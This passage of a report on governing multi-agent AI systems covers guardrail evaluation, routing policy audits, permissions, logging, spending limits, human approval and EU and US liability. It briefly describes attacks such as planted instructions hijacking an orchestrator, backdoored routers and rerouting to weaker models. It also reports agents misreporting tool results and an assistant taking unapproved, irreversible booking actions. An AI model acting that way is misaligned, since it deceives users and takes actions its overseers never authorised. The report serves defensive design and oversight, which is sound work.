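- The tool coverage check looks for a required tool that the agent has skipped.
- The relevance and cost check looks for unnecessary or repeated calls.

If a guardrail finds a problem, the agent gets feedback and up to two more attempts. If those also fail, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

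With Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrails corrected 30 of the 151 runs that had failed and caused two of the 429 that had succeeded to fail, raising the success rate from 74% to about 79%. Across the six models, the guardrails raised average scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the prompt changed those averages by −0.3 to +5.5 points and barely helped the strongest models.

But 121 of the 151 failures remained, even though the guardrails reviewed every tool call. The guardrails may have been unable to prevent some of these failures because they run only when an agent proposes a call. They can't correct an agent that stops too early or misreports a tool's result in its final answer.

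The results are better evidence about reliability than about security, because none of the three guardrails checks specifically for planted instructions. A $400 refund request with a valid order number could pass argument validation, and the other two guardrails would catch it only if they flagged the payment as irrelevant or detected that the agent had skipped a check on the order.

The guardrails may also be less effective elsewhere than the 30 corrected runs suggest, because the researchers designed them around failures they had often observed in agents. The researchers also used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write the tasks, run the guardrails and judge the results. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but if the model is wrong about which tool call is correct, the error could still affect all three stages.

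## What safety duties should the orchestration layer carry?

Lawyers, researchers and vendors disagree about whether the main safety checks in a system of agents should run in the orchestration layer, the tools or the models themselves.

### Where should the main checks run?

*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) argues that oversight should shift to the orchestration layer because interactions among agents create new risks of misalignment, where a system pursues something its users did not intend.

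The best argument for this position is that the orchestration layer has information about the whole task. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of a hospital agent that brings forward several patients' discharges. Each decision is justified on its own, but together they break the hospital's rules on observation periods. In the shop, one agent might refund a damaged item while another sends a replacement. The payment and shipping checks would each receive a valid request, and only software that follows the whole task would detect that the customer had received both.

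The orchestrator is often a language model, and planted text can take it over, as it did in OMNI-LEAK. Ordinary code around the orchestrator therefore has to enforce the safety rules, but it misses any action that doesn't pass through it.

OpenAI's approach is to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect. The argument for this is that the check works however the bad request came about. For agents that do authorised security testing, OpenAI recommends checking the target, the arguments, the caller's identity and the agreed dates before every sensitive call. However, a tool can't check who is calling unless the orchestration layer passes on the caller's identity.

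*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives a good reason to put some safeguards in the models themselves. Training a model not to produce prohibited content is more reliable than expecting every developer to build an overlapping filter. But the paper doesn't propose relying on models alone, and it adds that model makers can't foresee risks that arise only when someone connects the model to particular tools. For example, no model maker knows what the shop's customer originally paid. A router may also send the request to a model with weaker safeguards.

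These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each check can run where the necessary information is. The payment tool has the payment amount, and the model maker knows what the model can do. The orchestration layer controls which model answers, which permissions an agent receives and how much a whole task may spend, so it should carry the duties that depend on those controls.

### Routing as a policy that others can check

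A trained router's policy may be little more than a set of learned numbers and a threshold, so its operator can't easily show an auditor what it will do. Lotfi and colleagues propose three changes:

- Operators should write the routing policy in a form that software can verify against the rules governing the system.
- Routers should come with a record of their origin, covering their weights, training data and thresholds, because an attacker may have planted a backdoor before anyone installed them.
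- Routing decisions should go into the audit log, where a jump in expensive calls or an unexplained switch to a weaker model could reveal an attack.

These are directions for research, and Lotfi and colleagues have not built such a system. For the first, they cite *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a routing language. An operator writes rules that combine signals, such as whether the user has logged in or how strongly a message resembles a jailbreak. Each signal has a score between 0 and 1 and counts as true above a threshold. The rules form a decision tree that either chooses a model or blocks the request. Because the language has no loops or memory, a compiler, the program that turns the rules into working software, can analyse them in advance.

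Suppose the shop's first rule sends all logged-in customers to the weak model, and its second sends logged-in customers who mention a refund to the strong one. The second rule can never take effect, and the compiler would report this before the shop installed the policy. The compiler also rejects a policy that has no default for unmatched requests or refers to an undefined model.

The same file can produce checks for the gateway, the agents and the tools, so recompiling it after a change updates all three. If three teams maintain these checks separately, two may adopt a stricter jailbreak threshold while the third misses it.

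The compiler can fully analyse fixed conditions, such as a login or a keyword, but operators can only test a trained classifier, so the compiler's guarantees are weakest where they matter most for safety. Lotfi and colleagues call the language's decisions conflict-free without mentioning this limit. If the jailbreak classifier gives a real jailbreak a score of 0.05, the policy lets it through and the log accurately records the wrong decision. Someone with direct access to the stored log could also edit it. Chen and colleagues propose linking the entries cryptographically to expose such changes, but have not yet built this.

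Only the part that routes individual requests is in production. The rest is still at the prototype stage, with no results from real traffic. Chen and Liu are members of the project behind the language, but they concede that it isn't worthwhile for a company with one model, one tool and no compliance obligations.

A company that uses an outside router can't inspect the router's rules. *VeriRouter* (2026) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a router prove that it followed the policy it had committed to, without revealing the policy's private parts. An independent auditor could inspect those parts, including the list of eligible models, and record its approval in a public append-only log. The proof doesn't show that the policy is good, and the router still reads every request.

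### What existing guidance covers

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, published one for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives a real incident for most of its ten risks. The security company Aikido says the list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which means giving agents only as much autonomy as a safe, limited task requires.

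The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has a method called MAESTRO for finding threats, in which a team examines an agent system in seven layers. Microsoft has a taxonomy of how agents fail, which it updated in June 2026 after a year of testing such systems by attacking them. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the taxonomy emphasises supply-chain compromise and advises developers to build in protections from the start. Both help developers work out what could go wrong, but a duty must also specify what someone has to do about it.

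The most specific advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The table compares the document's advice with OWASP's list.

| Duty | Closest risk on OWASP's list | Advice from the six agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for every model | Supply-chain vulnerabilities | Approved lists of tools and outside components |
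| Identity and permissions across handoffs | Identity and privilege abuse; insecure messages between agents | A separate identity for each agent, with rights checked at every request |
| Record of which model answered | No direct match | Unified logs of exchanges between agents |
| Safe behaviour after a failure | Cascading failures | Stop and ask a person when uncertain |
| Spending limits | Cascading failures | Limits on the rate and length of agents' work |
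| Human approval | Exploitation of people's trust in agents | Approval before high-impact actions |

Neither document deals specifically with choosing among models. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The shop's refund agent reads customers' records and spends money, so its work may not fit that description.

### A minimum standard for every model

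Every model that a request can reach, including fallback models and the models that run worker agents, should meet a minimum safety standard for that kind of work. Adversa AI's suggestion of one safety filter behind every model comes close to this. An auditor like the one described in *VeriRouter* could check which models are eligible.

A minimum safety standard for every model would limit the damage from a rerouting attack, even an undetected one, because it would raise the safety of the weakest model. The standard should depend on the model's job. A model that sorts messages by topic needs less protection against planted text than one that reads attachments and can pay refunds.

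The main drawback is losing the cheapest models. At the illustrative prices used earlier, the shop pays $2.04 a day when the weak model handles nine requests in ten. If a sufficiently safe weak model cost three times as much, the bill would rise to $3.12, still far below the $15.00 it would pay to use the strong model for every request. The shop would also have to retest each model whenever its maker released a new version, and check that a safer model didn't refuse too many ordinary requests.

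### Identity and permissions that survive a handoff

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity. Agents should be able to delegate work without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

They illustrate the danger with a customer-support system much like the shop's. A company adds an outside scheduling component, gives it broad access and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on the old permission decisions. Because the company hasn't separated its agents properly, the attacker then reaches the ones that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every request would stop much of this.

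OMNI-LEAK showed that preserving the user's identity is not enough by itself, so a handoff should also carry the task's purpose. The receiving agent should get only the rights that purpose requires. The agencies similarly recommend narrowing an agent's rights for each sub-task and removing any extra rights when the sub-task ends.

Someone has to decide which rights each kind of task needs, and an agent may get stuck if a task unexpectedly requires others. The agencies also want a central service to approve each request, which creates a new point of failure. A service that runs 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, and no agent that depends on it can safely act during that time.

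### A record of which model answered

Lotfi and colleagues want routing decisions recorded in the audit log, and the agencies want logging turned on by default. A useful entry would include the model requested, the model that answered, the rule or score used to choose it, the reason for any fallback, and the user and agent involved.

A record helps the operator find the cause of a harmful action and prevent the next one, though it doesn't prevent the first. If the shop's agent leaks a customer's address, the staff need to know whether a cheaper model had taken over, perhaps because the usual one was overloaded. The record can still be incomplete or wrong. Anthropic's fallbacks can leave out the reason for a switch, and until providers sign their responses, an intermediary can give a false model name.

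Agents also shouldn't be able to alter the logs, which serve as evidence. The agencies recommend keeping agents away from them and having a person approve any request to delete entries.

Complete logs are expensive to store and hard to search because agents produce long, repetitive text. The logs also contain customers' private information. A routing entry is short, so a company could keep one for every request and delete the full conversations sooner.

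### Safe behaviour when a check or a model fails

OpenAI advises developers of security-testing agents to refuse an action if its reviewer times out or becomes unavailable, which engineers call failing closed. The agencies recommend that agents stop and ask a person when uncertain, but they also want systems to keep partly working when one function fails. The shop can do both by holding refunds until the payment check recovers while still answering questions about opening hours.

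When a gateway's first choice of model is overloaded, the gateway should switch only to models that meet the minimum standard for the task. If none is available, it should wait or pass the customer to staff. In the language that Chen and colleagues describe, a tie between two competing signals can send a request to the router's default option, so the default should be a safe choice rather than the cheapest one.

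Failing closed reduces availability. If a reviewing model failed on 5% of requests, the rate among Datadog's customers, the shop would hold up one refund in 20. One retry would reduce this to one in 400 if failures were independent, but an overloaded model often stays overloaded for a while. Simple checks in code, such as comparing two amounts, avoid most of this problem because they don't need a model.

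### Spending limits for the whole task

The agencies recommend limits that interrupt long-running tasks. They describe how a small flaw in orchestration can make agents replan and pass unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Lotfi and colleagues call the financial version of this failure "denial of wallet". A spending limit would stop such loops and cap the cost of a rerouting attack.

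A spending limit has to apply to the whole task. Suppose each agent may spend $1 and start three more agents, each with its own $1 limit. After three rounds of delegation, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents, which may spend $40 in total without any agent exceeding its limit. If agents instead have to share their parent's limit, the total can't exceed $1. Only the orchestration layer is well placed to enforce a shared limit, because a single agent doesn't know what the others have spent.

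A limit can also stop legitimate work halfway, for example after the shop has paid a refund but before it has updated the order. The system should reserve some of the budget for finishing or undoing interrupted work. The shop also needs a limit for each user, so that one attacker can't use up a shared budget.

### Human approval of consequential actions

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved either action.

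The agencies advise organisations to require human approval for actions where mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that human oversight is meaningful only if the software that triggers requests for it is well calibrated.

Too many requests make approval slower and worse. If the shop pays 100 refunds a day and each review takes two minutes, staff would spend more than three hours a day reviewing them. They might also stop reading carefully, as the testers in Anthropic's study seem to have done. Code can block any refund above the original charge, leaving staff to review only the few cases that need human judgment, such as suspected fraud. Reviewing five of those would take ten minutes.

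Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. OWASP warns that an agent's confident explanation can persuade people to approve something harmful. The approval screen should show the exact payment and the original charge from the shop's records, not only the agent's account of why the refund is due.

### Who is answerable under EU law?

The EU's AI Act mainly distinguishes between the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a finished AI system and the deployer that uses the system. The Act covers agents without treating them as a separate category, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) warns that a model provider's compliance does not cover an agent that another company builds on the model.

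The Act has no separate role for a router operator or a framework author. The table shows where they would probably fit, based mainly on the European Commission's *Article 25*, the current text on responsibility along the supply chain.

| Party | Probable role | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation and copyright duties, plus risk management for models with systemic risk |
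| Operator of a commercial router | Supplier of a service or component | A written agreement with the provider of any high-risk system that uses the router |
| Author of a free, open-source framework | Supplier | Exempt from that agreement |
| Company that puts an agent into service under its own name | System provider | The full high-risk requirements, if the agent is high-risk |
| Company that uses someone else's agent | Deployer | Separate duties for users, unless it changes the system enough to become its provider |

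The written agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply. The exemption for free, open-source components leaves a gap, because many agents depend on them. A company that builds a high-risk agent on a free, open-source framework remains responsible for the result, but this rule gives it no right to help from the framework's developer.

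A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The article doesn't specify whether adding a new model to a router counts as a substantial modification. The answer may well depend on how much the new model changes the system's behaviour.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. High-risk systems covered by product-safety law have until 2 August 2028. Once the duties apply, providers will need to build in human oversight and resilience to faults. The Act suggests backup or fail-safe plans for resilience.

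The high-risk rules probably wouldn't cover the shop's refund agent even after 2027, because the listed uses are in areas such as education and the administration of justice. If a college used the same software to decide admissions, the rules would probably apply. The Commission said in draft guidelines from May 2026 that a provider of a general-purpose system can't avoid the rules just by adding a disclaimer to its terms of service.

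Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the Commission's guidelines extend this duty to agents, which must also disclose whom they act for, even in a system of several agents. If the shop's triage agent can hand a customer to any of its specialists, each specialist may need to be able to make that disclosure.

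Researchers disagree about how well the Act fits agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that existing rules address the main risks in principle, though applying them needs further analysis. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act is poorly suited to agents, partly because responsibility is split among so many parties. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also finds that real supply chains are often more complicated than the roles in the Act.

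### The United States, and what contracts can settle

No US federal law in force divides these duties among model makers, router operators, framework authors and deployers. The six agencies' joint guidance is only advice, but the law firm Crowell & Moring predicts that compliance expectations will rise and recommends that companies keep records of how they reduced their risks (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026).

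Someone harmed by an agent would probably have to rely on a contract or ordinary negligence law. A negligence claim often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, which is hard to show when software from several companies combined to produce an unexpected action. The guidance could make foreseeability easier to show, because a company can't convincingly call a risk unforeseeable after six government agencies have described it.

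Gardhouse and colleagues note that US software suppliers have sometimes shifted risk to customers who had no practical control over it. A fair contract would give each party the duties it can perform. A router operator can promise to use only approved models, give notice before adding one, report which model answered and stop if no approved model is available. The shop can't do any of these things for an outside router, but it can limit its own refunds, decide what each agent may do and choose which payments its staff must approve.
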